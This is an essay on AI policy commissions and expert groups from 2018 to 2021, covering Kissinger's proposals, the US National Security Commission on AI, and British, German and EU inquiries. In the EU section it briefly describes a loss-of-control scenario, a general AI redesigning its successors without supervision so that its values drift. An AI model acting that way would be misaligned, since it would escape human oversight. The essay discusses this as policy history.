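Kissinger's essay appeared in The Atlantic's June issue and was online by May 19. The Trump administration had set out its own approach on May 10, when the White House brought together more than 100 officials, academics and executives to discuss AI in American industry. They talked about research, workers' skills, removing regulatory barriers and uses of AI in particular industries.

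At the meeting Michael Kratsios, the president's deputy assistant for technology policy, announced a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. Despite its name, it was not a committee of legislators. It consisted of the government's most senior research officials, with representatives from the National Security Council and the budget office, and it was to direct the AI subcommittee that the Obama administration had left behind. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Summary of the 2018 White House Summit on AI for American Industry* (2018) lists four tasks:

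- advise the White House on research priorities that involve several agencies
- consider partnerships with industry and universities
- improve the planning and coordination of federal AI research
- find ways to make government data and computing power available to researchers

None of these tasks concerned the dangers of AI. According to FedScoop's *White House announces creation of Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, the committee's mission was to coordinate federal work in order to "ensure continued U.S. leadership in this field".

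Kratsios also explained why the administration did not want to do more. He said it was "not in the business of conquering imaginary beasts" and would not accept international commitments "rooted in fear" of the worst case. He pointed out that the government had not regulated flight before the Wright brothers flew. He thought AI was still in its infancy, and that not knowing most of its benefits and problems was "no excuse for preemptive government intervention". Kissinger thought the same uncertainty was a reason to start studying AI at once. The two positions are less opposed than they sound, because a commission that only studies and advises does not regulate anyone. But the administration regarded the worst cases as imaginary, so it had little reason to fund a study of them.

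### The Mattis memo

Later in May, Defense Secretary Jim Mattis sent Trump a four-paragraph memo asking for a national AI strategy, with a copy of Kissinger's essay attached. The New York Times revealed the memo in late August in *Artificial Intelligence Is Now a Pentagon Priority. Will Silicon Valley Help?* (2018). Mattis argued that the United States was not keeping pace with China and other countries. China had announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030, partly through what it called "military-civil fusion".

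Mattis quoted Kissinger and, like him, asked for a presidential commission. But he wanted it to inspire a "whole of country effort" that would make the United States a leader in defense and in the broader "transformation of the human condition".

The last phrase is Kissinger's, but he had used it for a change that governments were failing to understand and that he wanted thinkers to examine before it went too far. Mattis used it for a contest that the United States should win. Kissinger had left room for this reading by writing that other countries had made AI "a major national project" and the United States had not. He had also asked for a "national vision" without saying what it should contain, so a defense secretary worried about China could easily define it in terms of that rivalry.

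Another, more immediate reason for Mattis to want the whole country involved may have been that thousands of Google employees were protesting against the company's work for the Defense Department on Project Maven, a contract Google soon decided to give up. VentureBeat took his phrase as a hint that he wanted more partnerships with private firms. The new Select Committee could coordinate federal research budgets, but it had no members from outside the government and could do little about such a dispute.

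Trump did not create the commission, but by the time the newspaper described the memo, he had signed the statute that set up the congressional commission on AI and national security. That idea cannot have come from Mattis, since Elise Stefanik had introduced her bill two months before he wrote, though his support for a commission may have helped.

### Kissinger's later versions, 2019 to 2023

Kissinger kept returning to the subject. In early 2019 he spoke at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) celebration of its new college of computing, while protesters outside displayed a banner calling him a war criminal. He told the audience that technology was "way ahead of the humanists", The Tech reported in *Henry Kissinger speaks at College of Computing celebration* (2019).

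That August he published a second essay in The Atlantic, *The Metamorphosis*, with Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher, the dean of the new college. They called the AI revolution "unstoppable" and argued that any country that tried to halt it would leave the future to others. They suggested instead that programmers might make digital assistants refuse to answer philosophical questions, hospitals might keep a person involved in reading X-rays, and auditors might correct AI systems that copied human values badly. They did not ask for a commission. One was already at work, chaired by Schmidt, and Kissinger spoke at its conference in November.

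The three men also explained why AI would be hard to bring under arms control. Arms control depends on each side showing the other what it has. But a country's advantage in AI may come from rivals not knowing what its systems can do, and it would lose that advantage by revealing this in negotiations.

*The Challenge of Being Human in the Age of AI*, published in The Wall Street Journal in November 2021, repeated the call for a commission and added a few details. The government would run it and staff it with "many thinkers in many domains," including medicine, agriculture, psychology, philosophy and history. The essay sought "a middle course" between deferring to AI and resisting it, one that shaped the technology around human dignity. It therefore favored guidance over restraint, a choice the 2018 essay had left open. It still set no deadline and gave the commission no powers. Schmidt, who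 wrote the essay with Kissinger, had only just finished chairing the congressional commission, so the two evidently thought that its work on national security had not covered what they had in mind.

Kissinger also had a less official model. As a graduate student he had known professors at Harvard, MIT and Caltech who met most Saturday afternoons to discuss nuclear weapons, and he credited them with the idea of arms control. He told TIME that AI needed "a number of little groups that ask questions". Such groups can start without a statute or an executive order, but they have no right to see anything that a company or an agency wants to keep secret.

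After 2021, Kissinger wrote and spoke more about catastrophe. Ignatius reports in *Why Artificial Intelligence is Now a Primary Concern for Henry Kissinger* that at Washington National Cathedral in November 2022, Kissinger called AI the new frontier of arms control and warned of "a mad race for some catastrophe". OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later. In May 2023, Kissinger told CBS that he was trying to call attention to the importance of AI, as he had done for nuclear weapons. Bove (2023) recounts in *Henry Kissinger says he wants to call attention to the dangers* that he added it was "a totally new problem intellectually", because in earlier arms races a strategist could at least develop a plausible theory of how to prevail.

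*The Path to AI Arms Control* (Kissinger and Allison, 2023) made the most specific proposal. Kissinger wrote the essay with Graham Allison, a Harvard scholar of nuclear strategy, and they published it in Foreign Affairs that October. They identified three differences between AI and nuclear weapons. Private companies were leading AI development instead of governments. Much of that development is difficult to observe, while inspectors can count missiles. AI was also advancing too fast for negotiations that last decades. They rejected a pause in development, which Musk had demanded, arguing that no great power had ever given up a technology that it feared a rival would use against it.

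They asked the president and Congress to establish a national commission that would propose mandatory safeguards. These would include continuously assessing the computing power needed to train the largest models and requiring companies to test each new model for extreme risks before releasing it. The members would be nonpartisan former leaders from business, Congress, the military and the intelligence agencies, following the example of the congressional commission that Schmidt had chaired. They also wanted President Biden and President Xi Jinping to discuss AI in person, advised by a group of American and Chinese scientists. Eventually, they wanted an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear facilities.

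This body was very different from the one Kissinger had requested in 2018. It had the clear job of restraint, but former officials and executives had replaced the philosophers and historians. That year Kissinger had predicted that governments would study security before the human condition, and five years later his own proposal also put security first. The change is understandable, because a commission can draft a testing rule for companies in a year, but it is hard to say what a commission on human consciousness would recommend to the president.

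The diplomatic half of the plan drew an objection from The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war*, which doubted that Washington could persuade Beijing to help build a system of controls while American export restrictions targeted China. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, argue that the leading AI laboratories can change global security faster than governments can write rules, so even an agreement between Washington and Beijing might come too late.

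Kissinger died on November 29, 2023, less than seven weeks after the arms control essay appeared. His last book on AI, *Genesis*, written with Schmidt and the former Microsoft executive Craig Mundie, came out a year later. According to Michigan Public's *6 unsettling thoughts Google's former CEO has about artificial intelligence* (2025), *Genesis* retells the Spanish invasion of Mexico in 1519, with the Aztecs in the role Kissinger gave the Incas in 2018. Neither Congress nor any president has created the commission he and Allison proposed.

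## The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, 2018 to 2021

Congress began work on an AI commission before Kissinger asked for one. Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican, introduced the *National Security Commission Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018* in the House on March 20, 2018, and a companion bill followed in the Senate on May 9. ExecutiveGov reported that Stefanik wanted the United States to become "the global leader" in AI for the sake of its security and economy.

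Neither bill passed on its own. Congress put a revised version into section 1051 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019, the annual law that sets military policy. Trump signed the act on August 13, 2018, at Fort Drum, in Stefanik's district. AIP called her the key lawmaker behind the provision.

### Ten questions

The statute gave the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) nine subjects and let it add others. A list in the organizational papers that NSCAI (2020) later released runs roughly as follows:

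- the competitiveness of the United States in AI, including investment and partnerships with companies
- ways to keep a technological advantage in national security and defense
- international cooperation and competition, including foreign investment in AI
- ways to encourage more spending on research
- education and incentives to attract talented people
- the risks of military AI, American and foreign, including the laws of war and the danger of escalation
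- the ethics of future uses in national security
- data standards, and incentives to share training data
- the evolution of AI and appropriate ways to manage it
- anything else relevant to the common defense

The first five questions are mainly about staying ahead, and the question on data is about giving developers more of what they need. Only one question mentions risks, and it covers only the risks of military use of AI. The ethics question could cover some harms to the public, but again only in national security.

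In her bill, Stefanik had asked the commission to look at measures to protect the privacy and security of data, but Congress replaced that with the broader question about the evolution of AI. The change removed the commission's only question on privacy and added one that could have covered loss of control. Congress also defined AI to include systems "designed to think or act like a human". The law therefore left the commissioners free to study machines more capable than people.

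### The members

Stefanik had proposed a commission of 11 members, chosen by the defense secretary and the leaders of the two armed services committees. The final statute provided for 15 members and also gave the Commerce Department and the committees on intelligence and commerce a role in choosing them. The senior Republican and Democrat on each of six committees named one member apiece. Inside Defense compiled the appointments from congressional records because the Pentagon would not comment.

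| Member | Position when the commission began | Appointed by |
|---|---|---|
| Eric Schmidt (chair) | Technical adviser to Alphabet, Google's parent company | Rep. Mac Thornberry (R) |
| Robert Work (vice chair) | Center for a New American Security; former deputy defense secretary | Sen. Jack Reed (D) |
| Safra Catz | Chief executive, Oracle | Rep. Devin Nunes (R) |
| Steve Chien | NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory | Rep. Adam Schiff (D) |
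| Mignon Clyburn | Open Society fellow; former communications regulator | Rep. Frank Pallone (D) |
| Chris Darby | Head of In-Q-Tel, a CIA-backed investment fund | Sen. Mark Warner (D) |
| Kenneth Ford | Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition | Sen. Bill Nelson (D) |
| José-Marie Griffiths | President, Dakota State University | Sen. John Thune (R) |
| Eric Horvitz | Director, Microsoft Research Labs | Rep. Adam Smith (D) |
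| Andy Jassy | Chief executive, Amazon Web Services | Rep. Greg Walden (R) |
| Gilman Louie | Partner, Alsop Louie Partners (venture capital) | Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross |
| William Mark | SRI International, a research institute | Defense Secretary Jim Mattis |
| Jason Matheny | Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University | Sen. Richard Burr (R) |
| Katharina McFarland | Consultant; former Pentagon acquisition official | Sen. Jim Inhofe (R) |
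| Andrew Moore | Head of Google Cloud AI | Defense Secretary Jim Mattis |

Six of the 15 commissioners, including Louie, worked for or advised Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon or Oracle. Louie sat on Google's Technical Advisory Board. Amazon and Oracle were in court at the time over a very large Pentagon cloud computing contract. Warner had first picked fellow senator Martin Heinrich, but withdrew the appointment after the Senate Ethics Committee advised that Heinrich could not serve.

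The list included no philosopher or historian. Matheny probably came closest to Kissinger's interests, having worked on threats to humanity's survival at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute before running the intelligence agencies' research office.

Congress gave the commission up to $10 million and an end date of October 1, 2020. When the Pentagon announced the members in January 2019, C4ISRNET's *Is $10 million and 22 months enough to shape the future* (2019) answered "Probably not". The first report was due within 180 days of the law's enactment, in February 2019, but the members did not meet until March 11. They delivered a four-page report on July 31. Work told reporters that there was "not a lot of substance in the report", according to C4ISRNET.

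### Briefings, working groups and draft laws

The commissioners all had other jobs. They met as a full group about every other month and split into four working groups, which met monthly and covered research, national security applications, the workforce, and international competition and cooperation. NSCAI (2019) told Congress that by July 2019 the members and staff had received more than 100 briefings, some classified. The speakers came from the intelligence agencies, the FBI, the National Security Council and the Office of Net Assessment, which studies long-term military rivalry for the Pentagon. C4ISRNET reported that the July meeting included classified briefings on counterintelligence threats.

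About 20 people worked for the commission that summer, including some on loan from the military services and civilian agencies. NSCAI's *Staff List*, published with the final report, has 44 names, not counting interns and outside contributors.

The commission could see a great deal of what the government knew. It also visited technology companies, but they could choose what to show it, and it did not test AI systems itself. A federal judge later ruled that the commission lacked "substantial independent authority", a legal standard that depends mainly on whether a body can compel evidence or make binding decisions.

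An early plan for the working groups included a broader question. Under "Preparing Our Citizens for an AI Future", it listed "How does the human experience change", which is close to what Kissinger most wanted a commission to ask. It also listed "How to accelerate acceptance and excitement" three lines below. By July 2019, the "Preparing Our Citizens" working group was responsible for building a national security workforce that could use AI, and its description no longer included the question about human experience.

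The commission's best decision about method was to issue recommendations every quarter, starting in March 2020, rather than wait for the final report. The members timed NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* to follow the president's budget request, while Congress was deciding what to authorize and spend in the next fiscal year. They attached a table of costs, along with draft legislation that congressional aides could paste into a bill. Most of their defense proposals moved money within the existing total, so legislators did not have to find new funds. According to the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a nonprofit that tracks AI laws, the commission voted on about 80 recommendations for its October 2020 interim report and adopted almost all of them.

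### EPIC v. NSCAI

For its first year, the commission did nearly all of its work in private. It held five full meetings between March 2019 and January 2020, announced none of them in advance, and did not admit the public.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a nonprofit that campaigns for privacy and open government, asked the commission for records and access to meetings. EPIC's *U.S. AI Commission Releases Initial Report, Priorities Ignored, Secret Meetings Continue* (2019) complained that the commission's four-page initial report did not mention the risks of AI or the danger of escalation, although Congress had told the commission to study both. The complaint was accurate but slightly unfair, since the report was little more than a work plan. When the commission did not produce the records, EPIC sued on September 27, 2019.

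EPIC relied on the Freedom of Information Act, which requires federal agencies to release existing records on request, and the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires advisory committees to open their meetings and records to the public. The government tried to keep both laws from applying to the commission.

On December 3, 2019, Judge Trevor McFadden ruled that the commission was subject to the Freedom of Information Act. The government had argued that the commission was not an agency, but McFadden noted that Congress had by statute made it an "independent establishment" in the executive branch, a category the act covers. "Congress could have hardly been clearer," he wrote, as Levine (2020) recounts in *Increasing Transparency at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*. The commission began releasing records the next month.

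After that defeat, the government argued that if the commission was an agency, it could not also be an advisory committee, so the open-meetings law did not apply. McFadden rejected this on June 1, 2020, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2020). He compared the commission to the Roman god Janus, who has one face looking back and another looking forward, because one law required it to release old records and the other to open future meetings. He saw no reason a body could not do both. Congress had also exempted other bodies from the open-meetings law in the same defense act, and could have exempted this one.

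The government's fallback argument was that the open-meetings law does not cover committees made up entirely of full-time or "permanent part-time" federal employees, and the statute had declared the commissioners to be federal employees. McFadden disagreed. He held that the commissioners were not permanent, because the commission was temporary, and not part-time in the legal sense, because they had day jobs and met at irregular intervals. He reasoned that the government's reading would let any agency avoid the law by briefly putting private citizens on its payroll. He ordered the commission to announce its meetings, open them to the public and make its records available.

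The commission held its first public plenary that July, sixteen months after its first private one. Some of the earlier sessions would have been closed anyway because of classified material. But by the time the public could watch, the commission had already chosen its subjects, published an interim report and begun sending advice to Congress.

The records EPIC obtained include an internal report on Chinese surveillance, which described the consequences as "draconian" but also called mass surveillance "a killer application" for AI. Other records are routine documents such as agendas and job descriptions.

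In March 2021 the commissioners named transparency as one of the two principles that guided their work. The *Preface* to NSCAI's final report lists five public plenaries totaling about 15 hours, more than 2,500 pages of released records and 700 pages of drafts posted for comment. It attributes the public sessions to the commission's status as a federal advisory committee but does not mention that the government had denied that status in court. The figures are respectable, and posting drafts was useful, but most of the openness began after a judge ordered it.

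### The final report

The commissioners unanimously approved the final report on March 1, 2021, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). Congress had extended the commission by a year, which left it seven months to promote its recommendations. On March 12, two House subcommittees held a joint hearing on the *Final Recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

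NSCAI's *Final Report* focuses on China. The commissioners wrote that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States in AI within a decade if trends did not change, and that the U.S. government was not organized to prevent this. The first eight chapters are about defending the country, and the other eight are about winning the competition. The commissioners asked for a White House technology council led by the vice president, a national academy to train digital experts for government, easier immigration for skilled workers, and a chip industry that would stay at least two generations ahead of China's. They also wanted the armed forces to be ready to use AI widely by 2025.

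Most newspapers reported the commission's figure of $40 billion for research, which it called a "modest down payment", according to VentureBeat. The members compared the effort to building the interstate highways and expected the government eventually to spend hundreds of billions. They also wanted non-defense spending on AI research to double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. That implies about $1 billion in 2021 and a total of $62 billion from 2022 to 2026. More than half of the total would have come in the final year, under a different Congress and possibly a different president.

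The commission called for "justified confidence" in AI systems. It recommended research on making them reliable and secure, more capacity at the Defense Department to test them, and a senior official in charge of responsible AI at agencies across the government. Its main reason was that if systems often failed or behaved unpredictably, leaders would not adopt them and Congress would not pay for them. This is a good reason to test, but the commission was treating failure chiefly as an obstacle to adoption. A body worried about catastrophe would also have asked which systems should not be used even if they passed the tests.

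The commission opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human input. It argued that such weapons can comply with the laws of war if they are properly designed and tested and a human commander or operator authorizes their use. It also argued that a ban was neither feasible nor in the country's interest at the time. It trusted the Pentagon's existing review procedures to keep American weapons safe and lawful. That trust is hard to reconcile with the chapter on testing, where the commission wanted the Pentagon to improve its testing because AI systems were becoming more numerous and complex.

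The commission's members worried that unchecked use of autonomous weapons around the world could escalate a crisis into a war nobody intended. They recommended talks with rival powers about AI and crisis stability, and international standards for developing, testing and using the weapons. Their most concrete proposal for preventing a catastrophe, which would have cost almost nothing, was for the United States to state publicly that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same promise from Russia and China.

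Critics mostly thought the commission had not gone far enough. The Center for AI and Digital Policy objected to its position on autonomous weapons and noted that the commission had not checked whether the United States was following the OECD AI principles, which the country had already agreed to. The Electronic Privacy Information Center welcomed several safeguards in the report, including mandatory risk assessments and an independent auditor, but complained that the commission had not asked Congress to ban any specific uses of AI.

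### General AI and Kissinger's concerns

The commission decided early not to spend much time on general AI. Its *Interim Report* (2019) acknowledged that many researchers hoped to build systems with the full range of human abilities and that the timing was "widely debated". But machines were still far worse than people at common sense and at applying what they learned from one task to another. The members therefore preferred to focus on "narrow" systems, and thought that using those responsibly would prepare the country for more autonomous ones later. They did write that AI's effects might range from harmless to "potentially, existentially threatening", and said there were no easy answers.

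The commission set general AI aside because machines could not carry learning across tasks, a reason most experts would have accepted in November 2019. That reason became weaker in mid-2020, while the commission was still at work, when OpenAI introduced GPT-3. This language model had begun to carry learning across tasks: it could translate, answer questions and write simple code after seeing a few examples, with no further training for each task. Yet the executive summary of NSCAI's *The Final Report* mentions neither general AI nor loss of control, and none of the 16 chapters listed in the report is about either. ChatGPT came out fourteen months after the commission closed.

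The commission addressed parts of Kissinger's three concerns. It took unintended results seriously where they involved unreliable software or military escalation. On decisions that nobody can explain, it asked for better auditing tools and a way for people to challenge government decisions made with AI. It had little to offer on human thought beyond the danger of foreign disinformation, which is real but much more familiar than the danger of people gradually letting machines think for them.

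In his letter with the *Final Report*, the executive director, Yll Bajraktari, wrote that AI, "like any technology", could create new problems. He said the staff had listened to fears about AI but had concluded that investing in it according to American values would transform the country and benefit the world. This conclusion was unsurprising, since the commission's statutory task was to consider how to advance AI.

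### Schmidt's investments

Schmidt was a billionaire technology investor while he chaired the commission. CNBC reported in 2022 that he had invested in AI companies during that time, but found no sign that he had broken any rule. Records released to EPIC showed that he had filed a 38-page ethics disclosure form.

The Tech Transparency Project, a nonprofit that investigates large technology companies, reported in *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry* that Schmidt's private foundation put $17 million into a fund connected to China's AI industry in 2019. The money went through a feeder fund to Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese private equity group with AI companies in its portfolio, according to Quartz. That November Schmidt signed the commission's interim report, which warned that China was using AI to "advance an autocratic agenda". The investment does not show that he was insincere.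 A foundation's stake in a broad fund is a weak motive, and if anything it gave him a reason to oppose the tighter controls the commission wanted on technology going to China.

The commission's domestic advice raises a stronger worry. The commission recommended a national research infrastructure built partly on cloud computing, which Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle all sell. It also wanted the armed forces to adopt commercial AI quickly, and the same companies compete for defense contracts. EPIC argued that the companies stood to profit from policies their executives had helped to write. The same concern arose over semiconductors. Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act* found that Schmidt and people close to him had helped shape a law that subsidizes American chipmaking and could benefit companies in his network of investments.

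The case for including industry is that it had most of the knowledge. By 2019 private laboratories had built many of the leading AI systems, and a commission of retired officials would have had to rely on the companies to tell it what was possible. Schmidt put this too strongly when he told NBC in May 2023 that "there's no way a non-industry person can understand what's possible" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). Matheny, Chien and Griffiths all understood the subject without working for a company that sold AI. Still, congressional leaders of both parties chose these executives deliberately, and everyone knew who employed them.

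It is harder to say what Congress should have done instead. Thomas Watson of IBM, who served on the automation commission of the 1960s, had dissociated himself from every recommendation about computers. If the executives on the AI commission had done the same, they would have had almost nothing to vote on. Congress could have called them as witnesses and appointed people with less money at stake as the voting members. It could also have required members to publish their investments, without losing any of the commission's expertise.

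### What the government adopted

The commission influenced legislation more than most commissions do, but one widely available figure for how many laws adopted its recommendations is wrong. *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021), an article in the newsletter The Batch, states that the recommendations were "enshrined in over 190 laws" that year and credits the figure to Wired magazine.

Congress did not pass that many laws in 2021. Public laws are numbered in order, and the defense act that President Biden signed on December 27, 2021, was only the 81st of a Congress that had opened on January 3. Even with the bills left over from the previous Congress that became law in the first days of January, the year's total is below 190, and most of those laws had nothing to do with AI. The figure may have started as a count of bills or separate provisions.

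The same article has a better figure from Tara Rigler, the commission's former spokesperson, who told The Batch that Congress had put 19 recommendations into the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021. The act became law on January 1, 2021, when the Senate overrode Trump's veto. Rigler had an interest in a high count, but 19 is plausible because the commission had spent the previous year sending Congress draft text for the act. The provisions included a test of recruits' computational thinking, AI training for the military's human resources staff, and money for research outside defense. Several of these are small. It is also hard to work out what share of the commission's recommendations Congress adopted, because the commission repeated and revised them from one quarter to the next and left no single total.

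In section 247 of the defense act for fiscal year 2022, Congress required the defense secretary to report annually for two years on each of the commission's recommendations that concerned the Pentagon. According to ETO AGORA's *FY2022 NDAA, Section 247*, he had to state whether the department would carry out each one, and give either a timeline and the resources required or a justification for not doing so. Most commissions can't get any answer from the government. But the rule applied only to the Defense Department, and a secretary could satisfy it by explaining why he disagreed.

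Some of the larger ideas also became policy, though the commission deserves only part of the credit:

- *Chips.* In July 2022 Congress approved about $52 billion for the semiconductor industry. The commission had argued for rebuilding it, but so had many others, and a worldwide chip shortage probably persuaded more legislators than any report.
- *Export controls.* In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China, and Japan and the Netherlands later adopted similar rules. The commission had recommended coordinated controls of this kind. Matheny had by then worked on technology and national security in the Biden White House.
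- *Diplomacy.* The State Department approved a new bureau for cyberspace and emerging technologies in January 2021, which Rigler attributed to the commission's concerns. Government auditors found that the department had not explained how the bureau would avoid duplicating the work of another agency.
- *Nuclear weapons.* In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is very nearly what the commission had asked for from China, three and a half years earlier.

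Research funding did not grow on the commission's schedule. Under its doubling plan, annual funding should have reached $8 billion by May 2024, when a group of senators led by Chuck Schumer was still calling for the commission's target of $32 billion a year.

The commission did well by its mandate, which was to advise on how the United States could develop AI faster for national security. Congress and two administrations accepted a good part of what it proposed. The government adopted far fewer measures on AI's risks, mainly because the commission had proposed far fewer. The commission's recommendations on testing covered systems the government would use, and it did not propose that anyone outside the companies test their most capable models before release.

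### The Special Competitive Studies Project

The commission closed in October 2021. That year Schmidt co-founded and funded a successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, and Bajraktari became its chief executive. Schmidt was still its chair and main funder in June 2025, when Fortune (2025) described it as a subsidiary of his family's foundation and an outgrowth of the commission. In a statement to a Senate forum on AI, Schmidt wrote that the project makes recommendations to strengthen America's "long-term competitiveness". The project also runs a large AI exposition in Washington, where companies and politicians meet.

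A commission normally loses its staff and influence once it delivers its final report, so a successor can keep pressing Congress to act on advice it has ignored. But EPIC regarded the project as a privatized version of the commission. No legislator appoints the project's leaders, and one donor supplies most of its money. The open-meetings law that EPIC had enforced against the commission does not apply to the project because the government did not set it up.

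## Parliamentary inquiries and expert groups outside the United States, 2017 to 2020

Congress told its AI commission to study how the United States could develop the technology faster. In the same years, European governments and parliaments asked more broadly how AI would affect people's work, rights and safety. A committee of British legislators held an inquiry, Germany formed a commission of legislators and outside experts, and the European Commission appointed a large expert group to write guidelines.

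### The House of Lords select committee

The House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the British parliament, set up a select committee in June 2017 to consider the "economic, ethical and social implications" of advances in AI. Eight months earlier, a House of Commons committee had asked for a standing commission on AI. The 13 members of the Lords committee included the sociologist Anthony Giddens, the film producer David Puttnam and the Bishop of Oxford, but no AI researcher. They heard 57 witnesses and received 223 written submissions. The chairman, Lord Clement-Jones, later told the House that the committee had also gone on visits and held workshops, and had reached a "high degree of unanimity" in nine months (Hansard 2018).

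The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence ended its inquiry in April 2018 with the report *AI in the UK*. The members knew about the warnings of catastrophe, and one of them began an article on the inquiry, SCL's *AI*, by citing Elon Musk's claim that AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons and Stephen Hawking's that it could end the human race. The committee discussed superintelligent machines but concluded that the real risks of AI were more mundane, though still pressing. It concentrated on jobs, bias, personal data, education and the power of a few large technology companies. Its conclusion was a fair description of the AI of 2018, but Musk and Hawking had been talking about later systems.

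The committee came closest to discussing loss of control when it considered weapons. One of its five proposed principles for a shared code of ethics was that nobody should give an AI system the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people. The committee also objected to the Ministry of Defence's definition of an autonomous system, which covered only machines that could understand "higher-level intent". No such machine existed, so the ministry could say that it had no autonomous weapons and would not develop any, whatever its existing systems did. The committee asked for a definition closer to those of other governments.

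The government replied in June 2018, according to UK Parliament's *Government responds to report by Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). It would not change the definition, but it agreed with the committee that Britain could rely on its existing regulators. This advice required no action from the government, since the committee had seen no need for a new regulator, as Bird & Bird's *Artificial Intelligence in the UK* noted.

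The Lords then checked on progress, which few commissions can do because they dissolve. In UK Parliament's *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence, says new Lords report* (2020), another Lords committee told the government to coordinate its AI policy better and to move from deciding what the ethics were to applying them. Nine months later, the government went further than the Lords inquiry had, saying in its national AI strategy that it took the long-term risk of "non-aligned" general AI seriously.

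### The Bundestag's study commission

In June 2018 the German parliament, the Bundestag, set up a study commission (*Enquete-Kommission*) on AI. Outside experts sit on such commissions as full members alongside legislators. According to INPUT Consulting (2020), the commission's 19 legislators and 19 experts held 94 meetings, including those of its smaller project groups.

Each party in the Bundestag received seats on the AI inquiry commission according to its size and named its own experts. *Besetzung der Projektgruppen der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz*, a membership list for the project groups, puts experts and politicians together under party headings. The computer scientist Katharina Zweig appears under the Left party, and her colleague Hannah Bast under the Greens. This arrangement kept the government from choosing all the experts and gave every opposition party specialists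 it trusted. It also meant that each expert had a political sponsor, which may have made it harder for them to change their minds in public.

Members who disagreed could write a dissenting opinion (*Sondervotum*). The project group on work noted in its summary, a Bundestag text, that the summary gave only the majority's position and that dissents would follow in the final report. Disagreement was normal in a body organized around parties. René Röspel, who led the Social Democrats on the commission, said in SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Künstliche Intelligenz ist die nächste Stufe der Digitalisierung* (2020) that the 38 members had debated, analyzed and "sometimes also quarreled".

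The commission delivered a report of about 800 pages on October 28, 2020. Bitkom (2020), the German digital industry association, praised it as a reference work. It was probably more useful as a reference than as a program for government, because few ministers will read a report that long.

It is hard to find a large policy that the commission caused. In December 2020 the German government revised its AI strategy and raised planned spending from €3 billion to €5 billion by 2025. But the governing parties had agreed on the extra money in June, as part of a pandemic economic package, almost five months before the commission reported. The commission was slow partly because 38 people from six party groups had to negotiate the text.

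### The European Commission's expert group

In March 2018 the European Commission advertised for up to 30 people to join a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence. It appointed 52 in June (European Commission, *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance*, 2018). The group had to write ethics guidelines first and then recommendations on policy and investment. The Commission had said in advance that neither document would bind it.

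Companies and their associations supplied half the members. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, counted 23 people from firms such as Google, Nokia, Airbus and IBM, and three more from lobby groups. They found only four specialists in ethics. EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) reported from internal documents that the Commission had first planned for fewer companies and more civil society groups. The European Trade Union Confederation joined only because one of its member unions gave up a seat. At least nine of the academics and civil society members belonged to institutions that received money from large technology companies.

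Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, defended the choice in a written answer to the European Parliament. Breton (2022) put the final membership at 50, with 23 from industry, and said the group had needed companies of different sizes and sectors because its work went far beyond ethics. That is a good reason to have companies advise on investment, but a weaker reason to let them help decide which of their own products are unacceptable.

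The group published its guidelines on April 8, 2019. They start from four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and "explicability", meaning that people can find out how a system works and who answers for it. The group derived seven requirements from these:

- people can supervise the system and make their own decisions
- it works reliably and withstands attacks
- it protects personal data
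- people can trace and explain what it does
- it treats people without bias, and everyone can use it
- it does good to society and the environment
- someone answers for its results and puts mistakes right

A voluntary checklist then turned each requirement into questions for developers. The group ran out of time to try it on real cases before publishing it, so organizations tested the published draft until December 2019, and the group issued a final version in July 2020.

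### The argument over long-term risk

General AI divided the expert group (AI HLEG) more than any other subject. Its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, released for comment in December 2018, opens a section on "potential longer-term concerns" with a warning that the members had not agreed on it. The argument for including the section was that such scenarios might be very unlikely but very harmful, so it made sense to devote some resources to reducing the uncertainty.

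One example was a general AI that designs its own, more powerful successors without supervision. Even if its makers carefully built human values into it, those values might not survive every redesign. This account of how people could lose control is more precise than anything Kissinger wrote that year.

More than 500 people and organizations commented on the draft, and they were as divided as the group. Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the group for the Commission, describes the dispute in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Members argued about general AI until the last hour of their last meeting. Most accepted that long-term risks deserved study, but the group could not agree on whether general AI was one of them.

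Smuha writes that opinions on this point often did not split along the lines between industry, academia and civil society. Klöver and Fanta reported that the two members who threatened to withdraw unless the section was removed were academics, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi. Jaan Tallinn, a technology investor who had co-founded a research center on existential risk at Cambridge, was on the other side, as CSER's *EU ethics guidelines published* mentions.

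In the final guidelines, the group cut the section to a short paragraph and a footnote. It still called for regular assessment of long-term concerns, but it removed the explanation of self-improving AI. In the footnote, it stated that some thought general AI or superintelligence could be such a concern and many others found this unrealistic. Klöver and Fanta slightly overstated the change when they wrote that the section disappeared completely and left only a footnote.

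### Metzinger's charge and the replies

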